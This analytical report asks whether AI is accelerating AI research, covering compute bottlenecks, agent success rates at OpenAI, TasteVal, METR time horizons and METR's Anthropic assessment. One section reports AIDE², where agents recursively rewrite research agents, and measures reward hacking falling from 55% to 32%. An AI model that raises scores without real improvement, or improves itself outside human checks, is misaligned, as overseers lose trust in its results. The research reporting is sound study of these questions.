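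Cunningham and colleagues think a near-term acceleration is more likely to be narrow, mostly in work that is easy to check, such as software, games and mathematics. This would matter beyond AI research because other fields use mathematics and software, but progress would be very uneven. A narrow system might also find a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which could quickly make AI better at almost everything.

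Some evidence suggests that AI progress is already uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster improvement on several measures from around the time reasoning models appeared, but no acceleration on WeirdML V2, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on working under such tight limits. If so, progress accelerated where developers directed their training, but the acceleration did not spread to a related task, though one test is weak evidence.

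The distinction also affects the calibration, because the ECI combines many kinds of tests. If models are improving faster at research than at everything else, one ECI point now corresponds to more research ability than it used to, and an estimate based on past models is too low. If training has improved models more at benchmarks than at research, the estimate is too high.

Even if broad capabilities accelerate, economic growth might increase less than people expect. In a review of the economics, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would by itself dramatically raise the growth rate. Automating research would bring that change sooner but might not cause it alone.

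### What would settle the question

The most useful measurement would be an experiment in which a lab gave its newest model to randomly chosen teams and an older one to the others, then compared how much research they completed. Research output varies so much that a 15% gain would be hard to tell from a 9% gain. The difference would be easier to detect if the two models were five ECI points apart, because the threshold of 15% a point would then be roughly a doubling of research effort, while 9% a point would be about a 50% gain. The trial would have to last long enough to measure useful discoveries, since a team can finish its coding sooner without learning more.

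Labs would also need to publish the training compute of recent models and how much more efficiently new recipes train small and large models. Researchers could use these figures to measure how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing and whether that growth depends on scale. To show how fast research effort is growing, labs would need to publish their spending on researchers, experiments and inference for research. They already have most of this information. Labs would have to repeat the calculation for each generation of models, because all three parts of the loop gain can change.

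OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* supplies some of the missing data by reporting how well the company's base models, the products of pretraining, predict text they have not seen. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same despite being almost three years apart, and that later models improved quickly. Toby Ord suspects that this pattern is partly a measurement error. If the pattern is real, OpenAI's pretraining has not made the steady progress that the estimate of the return to research assumes.

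The scores reflect both better algorithms and more compute, so measuring algorithmic efficiency also requires knowing the compute behind each model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes the steep gains of 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation.

Outside researchers can learn more with a company's cooperation, but they may not be able to publish it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster.

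## Can more research labour make up for scarce computing power?

Eth and Davidson halved their estimate of the return to research because a company with a fixed stock of chips can run only a limited number of experiments. They chose the size of that reduction by judgement. If AI gave such a company a thousand times as much research labour, progress might speed up greatly, or the new researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips.

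Machine-learning researchers rarely know in advance whether an idea will work, so they have to train one model with the idea and one without it, then compare them. Sceptics accept that clever people can design better comparisons and waste fewer of them, but they think a lab would eventually run out of such improvements, and extra researchers would then add nothing. Progress would then slow, because harder ideas take more experiments to find.

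AI companies spend heavily on experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went to final training runs. The rest includes experiments, basic research and the generation of synthetic data. Epoch based these figures on press reports of OpenAI's total compute bill and its own estimates of what each released model cost to train. We can't tell from this split whether labour could replace the experiments. A lab would spend this way if labour couldn't replace them, but also if compute were simply a cheaper way to make progress than hiring.

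### The ceiling on research output

Economists measure how easily one input can stand in for another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a lab that keeps its costs down will use about σ% more compute per researcher. The usual formula assumes that σ is the same however lopsided the mix of inputs becomes:

*Y* = [½*K*<sup>ρ</sup> + ½*L*<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

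Here *K* is compute, *L* is research labour and *Y* is research output, meaning the pace of software progress, each measured relative to today's level. The formula uses the same kind of average that Benjamin Jones used to combine research tasks, with ρ (rho) in place of his θ.

Suppose compute stays at 1 and labour grows without limit. If ρ is below zero, *L*<sup>ρ</sup> shrinks towards zero, and output approaches (½)<sup>1/ρ</sup>. With σ at 0.5, ρ is −1 and the ceiling is 2, so unlimited labour can at most double the pace of research. With σ at about 0.83, ρ is −0.2 and the ceiling is 32.

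| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With a million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

Ten times the labour would produce quite similar results whether σ is 0.5 or 1, but with a million times the labour the results would differ 500-fold. We can therefore learn little from modest changes in staffing about a company with millions of AI researchers.

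The ceiling also depends on the weights. If compute had a weight of two-thirds, roughly its share of the cost of developing models, the ceiling at a σ of 0.83 would drop from 32 to 7.6. But whatever the weights, there is a ceiling if σ is below one and none otherwise.

### Opposite answers from the same four labs

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how σ affects a software-only feedback loop. If σ is above one, the loop can sustain itself under much the same condition as in the previous section. If σ is below one, research effort has a ceiling, and progress keeps accelerating only if each advance makes the next so much easier that a human staff of constant size would already produce accelerating progress. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

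They then estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over the decade, so they could look at how strongly the companies responded. The more easily a company can use compute in place of people, the more compute per employee it should buy as the price falls, and a company that needs the two in fixed proportions should hardly change the mix. The estimated σ was 2.58, which means that halving the relative price of compute would lead a company to use about six times as much per employee. On this evidence, compute would not cap progress.

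Whitfill and Wu also tried a version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. If compute becomes ten times cheaper while the largest runs grow a thousandfold, an experiment that uses 1% of the compute of such a run costs a hundred times as much as before. By this measure, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies kept paying for experiments. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that no amount of labour can make up for missing experiments.

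The two answers come from the same companies in the same years, and there are arguments for each. If raw compute were the right input, adding the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, but it changed it completely. That counts in favour of the version with large experiments, but that version relies on the weakest data. The companies do not publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio that The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, although the calculation depends on how that number changes. Epoch's figures for the same company and year imply that other research used nine times as much compute as the final training runs, presumably because The Information's "training" figure included many large experiments.

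The first version's result also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu changed the calculation, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below one and implies a ceiling of about 300. They describe the result as qualitatively similar. Training runs grew while compute prices fell throughout the period, and four companies are too few to separate the two effects.

### Why Davidson doubts the bottleneck

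Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) responds to the objection that scarce computing power would limit AI progress. Researchers at Epoch had taken an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 from a study of American manufacturing, which implies that AI software could never improve more than about six times as fast as it does now. Davidson was told that estimates from across the economy imply ceilings from 2 to about 100 times the current pace. He thinks none of these estimates is much evidence about AI research.

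The economic studies typically compare workplaces whose ratio of labour to capital differs by about a factor of two, whereas automated research could change the ratio by factors of thousands. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster research would go if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median guess was a sixfold speed-up. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they address the effect of better researchers, which the economic studies do not measure.

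Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods. Charles I. Jones suggested that firms gradually invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have, as factory owners eventually did with electric motors. Davidson thinks that fast AI researchers could make such changes in days or weeks. Nobody has tested this, and some of the changes would themselves need experiments.

Davidson also argues that software progress reduces the compute each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability with the same chips. A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and that their number would not rise because the largest runs use the better algorithms too. Davidson answers that this "proves too much". Over the previous ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster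 than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run significantly fewer experiments close to that size. If these experiments were a tight bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed down.

This is good evidence against a σ near zero. It is weaker evidence against a σ of, say, 0.7, because the number of researchers was rising quickly, which may have made up for part of the loss. It also conflicts with Whitfill and Wu's assumption that the number of large experiments stayed constant. Their near-zero estimate depends on that assumption, which Davidson thinks is wrong.

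Davidson's other main argument is that low values of σ have absurd consequences. If σ were 0.5, trillions of superintelligent researchers could not quite double today's pace of progress. Davidson thinks they could at least run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early, choose better ideas and optimise every part of the software. He finds it implausible that research could never exceed 10 times today's pace, and somewhat implausible that it could never exceed 30 times, which puts σ between about 0.83 and 1. He might be right, but the two sides disagree about this maximum speed, and he concedes that a sceptic could accept a low one.

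A company would also need only one route to better AI that uses little compute, perhaps better training data or better tools around an existing model. Davidson concludes that compute probably would not hold back a software explosion at first but might well do so later. He gives a 10–40% chance of a 100,000-fold rise in effective compute within a year without more hardware. Anson Ho expects strong bottlenecks, yet his 15% estimate for a similar event is within that range.

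### Ideas that pay off only at scale

Small experiments can replace large ones only if an idea's value shows up in a small model. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this for the main improvements in language models. Ho relies on their comparison of LSTMs with Transformers.

Gundlach and colleagues also changed one component of a small Transformer at a time, such as the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the model's numbers during training). For each change, they measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy in predicting text. Most changes gave less than a twofold gain. Together with the switch from an LSTM, the changes gave a 7.9-fold gain, while multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold. Even after adding other improvements from published work, the researchers could account for less than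 a hundredfold gain at small scale from 2012 to 2023, or at most about 1.5-fold a year. An earlier estimate for language models was 22,000-fold over the same period, or about 2.5-fold a year.

They explain most of the gap by improvements that become more valuable as training runs grow. Their reconstruction gives a 3,360-fold gain at the scale of 2023 training runs. The switch from LSTMs to early Transformers accounts for 352-fold and a better balance between model size and data for another 3.7-fold, leaving about 2.6-fold for everything else. These figures are extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters. Ho's figure of more than 20,000-fold comes from the same experiments, so the totals depend heavily on the method of extrapolation.

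If Gundlach and colleagues are right, Davidson's argument from history is weaker, because growing training runs could have hidden a shortage of large experiments. A lab whose training runs stopped growing would also lose the progress that came from their growth, even if its researchers never had to wait for an experiment.

Small experiments can also lead researchers to the wrong conclusion. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended how to split extra compute between larger models and more training data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues showed that labs should have been using more data. Others later traced the error partly to the small size of the original experiments, which only more compute could have fixed. They also blamed choices such as leaving some of a model's parameters out of the count, which more careful researchers could have avoided with little extra compute.

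Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Ho's essay for Epoch AI. Ho adds that some valuable methods would not have helped small models much. For example, training GPT-2 to reason through a problem before answering would probably have done little. He thinks that better data may depend less on scale, because capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute.

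### Getting more from each experiment

A researcher with good judgement needs fewer experiments to reach the same result. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how much compute this saves, using eight open-ended research tasks in areas such as selecting data for pretraining and fine-tuning existing models. In each attempt, a "Researcher" proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code and ran them. The agent was the same in every attempt, so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use one Nvidia H100 chip for 40 hours, running one experiment at a time.

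The Researcher was either one of 20 AI models or one of 24 human experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts tried each task, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments, and the best attempt became the standard. A model was twice as efficient if it reached a score after 20 hours of chip time and the expert took 40. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed a little under half the experiment compute.

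This is direct evidence that better research judgement can replace compute, but only in small experiments. The tasks had clear scores that usually took under ten minutes to compute, and the Researchers did not have to choose the problem. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts', though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a truly new component, but neither did any of the experts', so the tasks may not reward invention.

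The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, relative to the experts', have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Models are quickly getting better at reaching an expert's result efficiently, but more slowly at going beyond it, which is what a company with a fixed supply of compute would care about most.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether more thinking saves compute, which is closer to the question of whether research labour can substitute for it. They made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments until it had produced at least 200,000 tokens (pieces of text) or the current experiment had finished. It began to write down predictions before experiments and set conditions for stopping them. It became 1.38 times as efficient, but the confidence interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is also consistent with no gain.

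The extra thinking raised the total cost of an attempt by 53%. AI research labour also runs on chips, so replacing experiments with AI thinking moves some of a lab's compute from experiments to inference. In this case, a 1.38-fold gain saves about 11 of the 40 hours, worth less than $30 at the price Jaffe and Sherburn used, while the extra thinking probably cost over $100. But if the experiment needed a thousand chips, the same thinking could save thousands of dollars.

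Better judgement could also strengthen the feedback loop. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that, under Cunningham and colleagues' assumptions, the recent trend in judgement would probably make the loop self-sustaining in a lab where AI did all the research, but not reliably in one that still spent a third of its budget on people. Their calculation assumes that judgement improves as fast on thousands of chips as on one.

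### What OpenAI's researchers would give up

In November 2026 OpenAI published a survey that asked its research staff what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute, and the median answer to a separate question was 40% of the team's headcount. The sample was 101 people, according to a Russian-language news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Infobae reported that in another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to the combined help of a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

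The answers suggest that researchers value agents enough to give up a scarce resource to keep them. But the answers do not determine σ, as a rough calculation (not OpenAI's) shows. If agents simply multiply the work each person does, and 60% of a team with agents gets as much done as the whole team without them, agents make each person about 1.67 times as productive. The compute answer then implies that the whole team, with 1.67 times the labour and 70% of the compute, would match its old output. With equal weights in the formula, σ is about 0.54, which implies a severe bottleneck, but if compute has a weight of two-thirds, σ is about 4, which implies none.

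People also find it hard to predict how they would work without something they use every day. A team might accept less compute for three months because it could postpone its largest experiments, but refuse the same cut for two years.

OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Even so, the company warned in September that the supply of compute may increasingly decide how fast experiments can run. The number of experiments per active experimenter had reached a record in August, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. If agents let each person start more experiments, the wait for chips gets longer.

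### Measuring substitution directly

Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to estimate σ, and Ho suggests studying what happens to software progress when researchers are short of compute. A lab could combine the two ideas by assigning similar research problems at random to teams with different amounts of labour and compute. It could vary labour by giving some teams ten times as many AI agents, which would be easier than hiring ten times as many people.

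The obvious experiment would be to increase a team's labour and keep its compute the same. The table shows the output the formula predicts for that team, and for a team with the same extra labour but only a tenth of the compute. The formula gives labour and compute equal weight, and an ordinary team's output is set to 1.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | 10 times the labour, same compute | 10 times the labour, a tenth of the compute |
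|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 3.0 |

Research results vary so much between teams that a lab could hardly tell an outcome of 2.8 from one of 3.2. If the lab cut compute while adding labour, the predictions would span a fifteenfold range. The trial would also need a group that lost compute but gained no labour, because the result depends on the weights as well as on σ.

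The lab would have to test each team's discoveries in a large training run. Otherwise, the teams with little compute could do well by finding tricks that work only in small models. The lab would also have to count the chips that run the agents separately from those that run experiments. It would have to give some teams a better model instead of more copies of the same one, since better agents and more agents may not make up for scarce compute equally well. Teams would need months to adapt, because methods designed for plentiful compute work badly without it.

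A cheaper pilot could use TasteVal's tasks and vary both the hours of chip time and the amount of thinking. On single chips, it could estimate σ for small experiments within weeks. The lab would then have to repeat it with larger models to find out whether σ falls as experiments grow, which Gundlach and colleagues' results give some reason to expect.

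## How much research work can be handed to AI systems?

Extra AI researchers can make up for scarce chips only if people can give them research work and trust the results. The argument that scaling and abstraction reinforce each other depends on broader requests saving more human effort. But the results of a broad request can take longer to check, and if they are wrong, someone has to redo the work.

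### When handing over a task pays

Suppose a researcher could do a task alone in three hours. Describing it to an agent takes 15 minutes, and checking the result takes some time too. If the agent has failed, the researcher does the whole task alone. Handing it over saves time on average if

time to specify + time to check < chance of success × time to do the task alone.

The table shows the researcher's average time in minutes, compared with 180 for working alone. The first two success rates are OpenAI's estimates for tasks of two to four hours in March and October 2026, and the third is hypothetical.

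| Agent's success rate | 5-minute check | 30-minute check | 90-minute check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 159 | 184 | 244 |
| 46% | 117 | 142 | 202 |
| 90% | 38 | 63 | 123 |

Delegation saves a researcher time only if checking the result takes less than 26 minutes at the March rate, or 68 minutes at the October rate. Even with a five-minute check, delegation at the October rate saves only about a third of the researcher's time, because more than half the tasks still have to be redone.

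This assumes that the check catches every failure. Suppose instead that a 30-minute check misses one failure in ten, and that each missed failure wastes two working days because other experiments build on it. At a success rate of 46%, the average time rises from 142 minutes to 184, and the researcher would do better working alone.

Other simplifications make delegation look worse than it is. A researcher can often repair an agent's work instead of starting again, and can do something else while the agent runs.

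### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

In November, OpenAI estimated that agents' success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October, alongside a rise from 23% to 46% on shorter tasks. These are estimates because nobody graded the work task by task. In September, OpenAI explained that an AI agent had classified researchers' sessions with coding agents as successes or failures. The company sorted tasks by how long it estimated a person would take and left out those with uncertain outcomes. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the November figures use an updated method and count only tasks that agents finished without human intervention.

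Leaving out uncertain cases probably makes the agents look better than they are. If OpenAI could not tell whether a task had succeeded, the researcher who received the result may have had the same difficulty, and such tasks take the most effort to delegate.

Success varied widely by type of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI's summary with those from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. The figures cover August to mid-October, and some categories may overlap.

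| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

With differences this large, the average can rise without any agent getting better. If agents' success rates stayed at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on serving-code tasks, raising monitoring's share of the work from 9% to 39% would lift the average from 30% to 46%. OpenAI's mix moved in roughly this direction. In September the company reported that the use of agents for monitoring and technical help, the two kinds of work at the top of the table, had grown notably since January. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they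 delegate.

A shift towards harder requests would have the opposite effect. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied people who use OpenAI's Codex on personal accounts. The share who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Some of OpenAI's measured improvement therefore probably comes from a change in the mix of requests, but the published figures do not show how much.

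The more reliable evidence may be that researchers ask their colleagues for help less often. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help colleagues troubleshoot experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team ended its sessions. The number of questions also fell in one of the main internal technical support channels, and OpenAI found no sign that they had moved to another channel staffed by people.

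Over half of the delegated four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded in the six months before the September report involved at least one human intervention. Researchers also complain of work that looks finished but contains mistakes, which is the unfavourable case in the arithmetic above.

Anthropic uses a looser measure. By its own index, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises, and that the index relies partly on ratings by Claude. Infobae reports that no task Anthropic measured ran entirely without people.

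### Clean tasks and real research

Tests outside the companies show faster progress. Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported in November that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. If the trend continued, the horizon would reach a working month, about 170 hours, around September 2027.

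That would not mean a company could hand over a month of research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compared benchmark results with internal data from OpenAI and Google. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear requests and faulty tools, and on tasks of about nine minutes at Google. The task lengths predicted from benchmark scores are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

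The gap is smaller at the 50% success rate that METR's headline figure uses. OpenAI's estimated success rate falls only from 46% to 35% when tasks double in length. A curve like METR's, fitted to those two points, reaches 80% at about a quarter of an hour and 50% at a little over two hours, which is still only about a twelfth of 27 hours. But METR times people who are new to a task, and Naam notes that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast, which could explain most of the difference. The curve is rough because it is fitted to only two points, but it suggests that task length matters less than the kind of work.

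METR agrees that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, and it found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result. In one of its studies, maintainers of open-source software would have rejected about half of the code changes that had passed the automatic tests. METR calls it naive to read such benchmark scores as usefulness. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* adds that, as METR had acknowledged, the tasks never involve working with other agents and rarely limit resources or punish mistakes. A researcher launching a large training run faces all of these difficulties.

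METR's update therefore added tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR does find improvement on hard-to-score tasks, but starting from a much lower level.

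*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in AI as Normal Technology, describes the closest test of open-ended research, run by a team based at Princeton. The team asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions. Agents then had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute and model use to answer them. The researchers rejected both papers the agents produced.

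The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them after tests on poor or synthetic data. They abandoned their most ambitious targets within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. Their own AI reviews identified many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

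Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred the approaches they had taken themselves. Still, neither failure seems to come from a lack of technical skill, so a longer time horizon on coding tasks would not necessarily fix either one.

### An agent that rewrites research agents

When research has a clear score, though, AI can already improve the tools that do it. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, tested this at the company Weco AI. Their system, AIDE², improves an agent's harness without changing the language model. The harness is the code around the model that decides what to try next, what to remember and how to check results.

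The system has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent gets a piece of code and a score to raise. It proposes changes until it has used up a fixed budget, then submits one solution, which the system grades on hidden data. The agent's grade is its average over tasks in machine learning, algorithm design and harness design. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the earlier versions of the research agent with their grades, and rewrites the best one. If the new version earns a higher grade, it becomes the starting point for the next rewrite. Because every version has the same budget, an improvement can't come from a larger budget.

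In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, seven of which raised the best grade. That grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The first two improvements came within six attempts, and the other five took 79 more. Of two further runs, one accepted two rewrites and the other accepted four.

Keeping the highest of many noisy grades tends to exaggerate progress, so results on four sets of tasks not used for selection are better evidence. The final agent matched or beat the human-engineered one on all four, including weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the selection tasks. However, the version from step 47 did better than the final one on two of the four, so later rewrites did not help everywhere.

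Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking, or raising a score without improving what it is supposed to measure. On a separate set of programming tasks, the rate fell from 55% to 32% over the run, compared with 39% for the human-engineered agent. The loop did not select directly for less reward hacking, though grading on hidden data would tend to favour real improvements.

This is good evidence that AI can improve a research agent and that the gains carry over to new tasks. It is much weaker evidence of a feedback loop, which would require the improved agents to be better at improving agents. Weco's human-engineered agent did all the rewriting in the main run and was not itself changed. It also ran on a more capable model than the agents it rewrote. When the researchers gave one of the improved agents that job, it also found improvements, but the results were too noisy to show whether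 it did the job any better.

### Cheap checks come first

A computer could score every task in the AIDE² experiment. Such work is easier to delegate. It is also easier to train models for, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts and so requires a way to identify them. Naam adds in *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?* that in fields such as chess and formal mathematics, computers can generate unlimited practice material and check the answers without waiting for people or the physical world.

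An agent can write a new kernel, a small program that performs one calculation on a chip, then compare its output with the old one's and time both, often within minutes. A company can therefore let agents try hundreds of versions and keep the fastest correct one. A new network design is harder to check because it has to be used to train a model before anyone knows whether it works. Results from a small model can mislead, since the Transformer's advantage over older designs grew with scale. If checking a kernel cost $1 and checking a design at full size cost $1 million, the budget for testing one design would pay for testing a million kernels.

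Automatic checks also make a low success rate tolerable. If an agent succeeds a quarter of the time and its attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in four attempts 68% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because models fail every time on some tasks, but an automatic check at least saves people from spending time on the failures.

OpenAI uses this approach to keep ChatGPT fast. When the service slows down, an agent looks for the cause and proposes a fix, and an engineer reviews it. After the fix goes live, another agent checks whether speed has returned to normal. OpenAI reports that in just over three months, the system opened more than 1,700 investigations and found the cause in over 600. To build it, engineers first steered the agents by hand, then wrote down their method and tested it on past slowdowns.

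OpenAI's own success rates complicate this account, because writing inference and serving code has the lowest rate in the table even though speed is easy to measure. But code that serves millions of users also has to give correct results under heavy load and work with the systems around it, which is probably harder to test. A slowdown from a known normal speed is a narrower problem than writing new serving code. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks in this area because they can test the results, which would lower the success rate without making delegation less useful.

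Even in mathematics, proofs written in ordinary prose take work to check. On 6 October, OpenAI published results from an internal model, including formal versions of many proofs, which a computer can check. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI. Formal proofs avoid most of this work, but AI research has no equivalent way to check a claim that a new training method will still work at a hundred times the scale.

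So the order in which research tasks are automated is likely to depend more on how much work it takes to check the results than on how hard the thinking is. This could produce the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

### What researchers expected in 2024

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies, held in March 2024, before agents could do much research work. Interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, replaced every employee, giving 900 times as much thinking. The researchers guessed that progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast, and most named the time and compute that experiments need as the main limit.

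The scenario assumed that AI could do every task, so the researchers interviewed did not directly rank which tasks are hardest to hand over, but their answers do show which skills they thought mattered most. One called choosing experiments a crucial skill, but said that many people already have it and that noisy results limit it. Another expected substantial speed-ups once AI matched people at setting priorities and planning research. A third worried about a subtle kind of bug, in which a researcher is confused about the question, implements the experiment correctly and realises only afterwards that it was pointless.

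The researchers also said that coding time limited small experiments more than compute did. That limit has changed the most. TechRadar reports that OpenAI researchers can now test experimental tools in a day instead of several. Choosing the next experiment has begun to change too, since the best models in TasteVal used experiment compute more efficiently than human experts on small, well-defined problems. Confused questions remain a risk, and agents may make it worse, because a researcher who needed a week to build an experiment also had a week to notice that it was pointless.

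### Testing an agent's research judgement

Companies could easily mistake busier agents for agents with better judgement. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text its agents produced. That share would be a poor measure of judgement even if it rose, because a decision to abandon a project takes one sentence while the project's code takes thousands of lines. Asking researchers whether an idea was theirs or the agent's is also unreliable when it came out of a long conversation between them.

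A better test would start with the choice of problem. A company could ask agents and researchers to propose projects towards the same broad goal, then give every project the same compute and staff, without telling the staff whether it came from an agent or a researcher. A project would succeed if its result still helped in a large training run. If one in ten of the researchers' projects succeeded and one in five of the agents' did, the company would need about 200 projects from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few research groups could run that many projects at full scale, so a first version would have to use smaller models and confirm only the best results in large ones.

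The test should also record when agents give up. An agent with good judgement would keep pursuing an ambitious idea after one bad result caused by poor data, and would drop a weak idea before spending the whole budget on it. The agents in the Princeton experiment did roughly the reverse.

A company could show agents old proposals and see whether they pick the ones that worked. This would be cheaper than running new projects, but the company knows the outcomes only of projects its researchers chose to run. If an agent prefers an idea they rejected, nobody can say whether the agent was wrong unless the company uses compute on some projects its researchers would have turned down.

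## Has AI research already sped up?

A company's AI systems can take over more research tasks without its models improving any faster, for example if researchers spend the time they save on checking results or on experiments that teach them little. A better test of whether research has sped up is whether the models began to improve faster once researchers relied on AI. In 2026 Anthropic let METR look for such a change in its internal data, and METR concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

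### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), their combined time was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, and they interviewed about 15 employees. According to METR's summary, reproduced in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the data they saw included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, the history of the company's algorithmic efficiency, headcount, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

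The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the METR staff on the project judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise them.

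The estimate depends on choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across the alternatives METR tried, and at the low end the acceleration almost disappears. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggests that the gap may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understate how good its models were, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

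METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but is substantially uncertain about this. If the 80% applies to the measured rate, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. METR thinks other causes probably mattered a great deal in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

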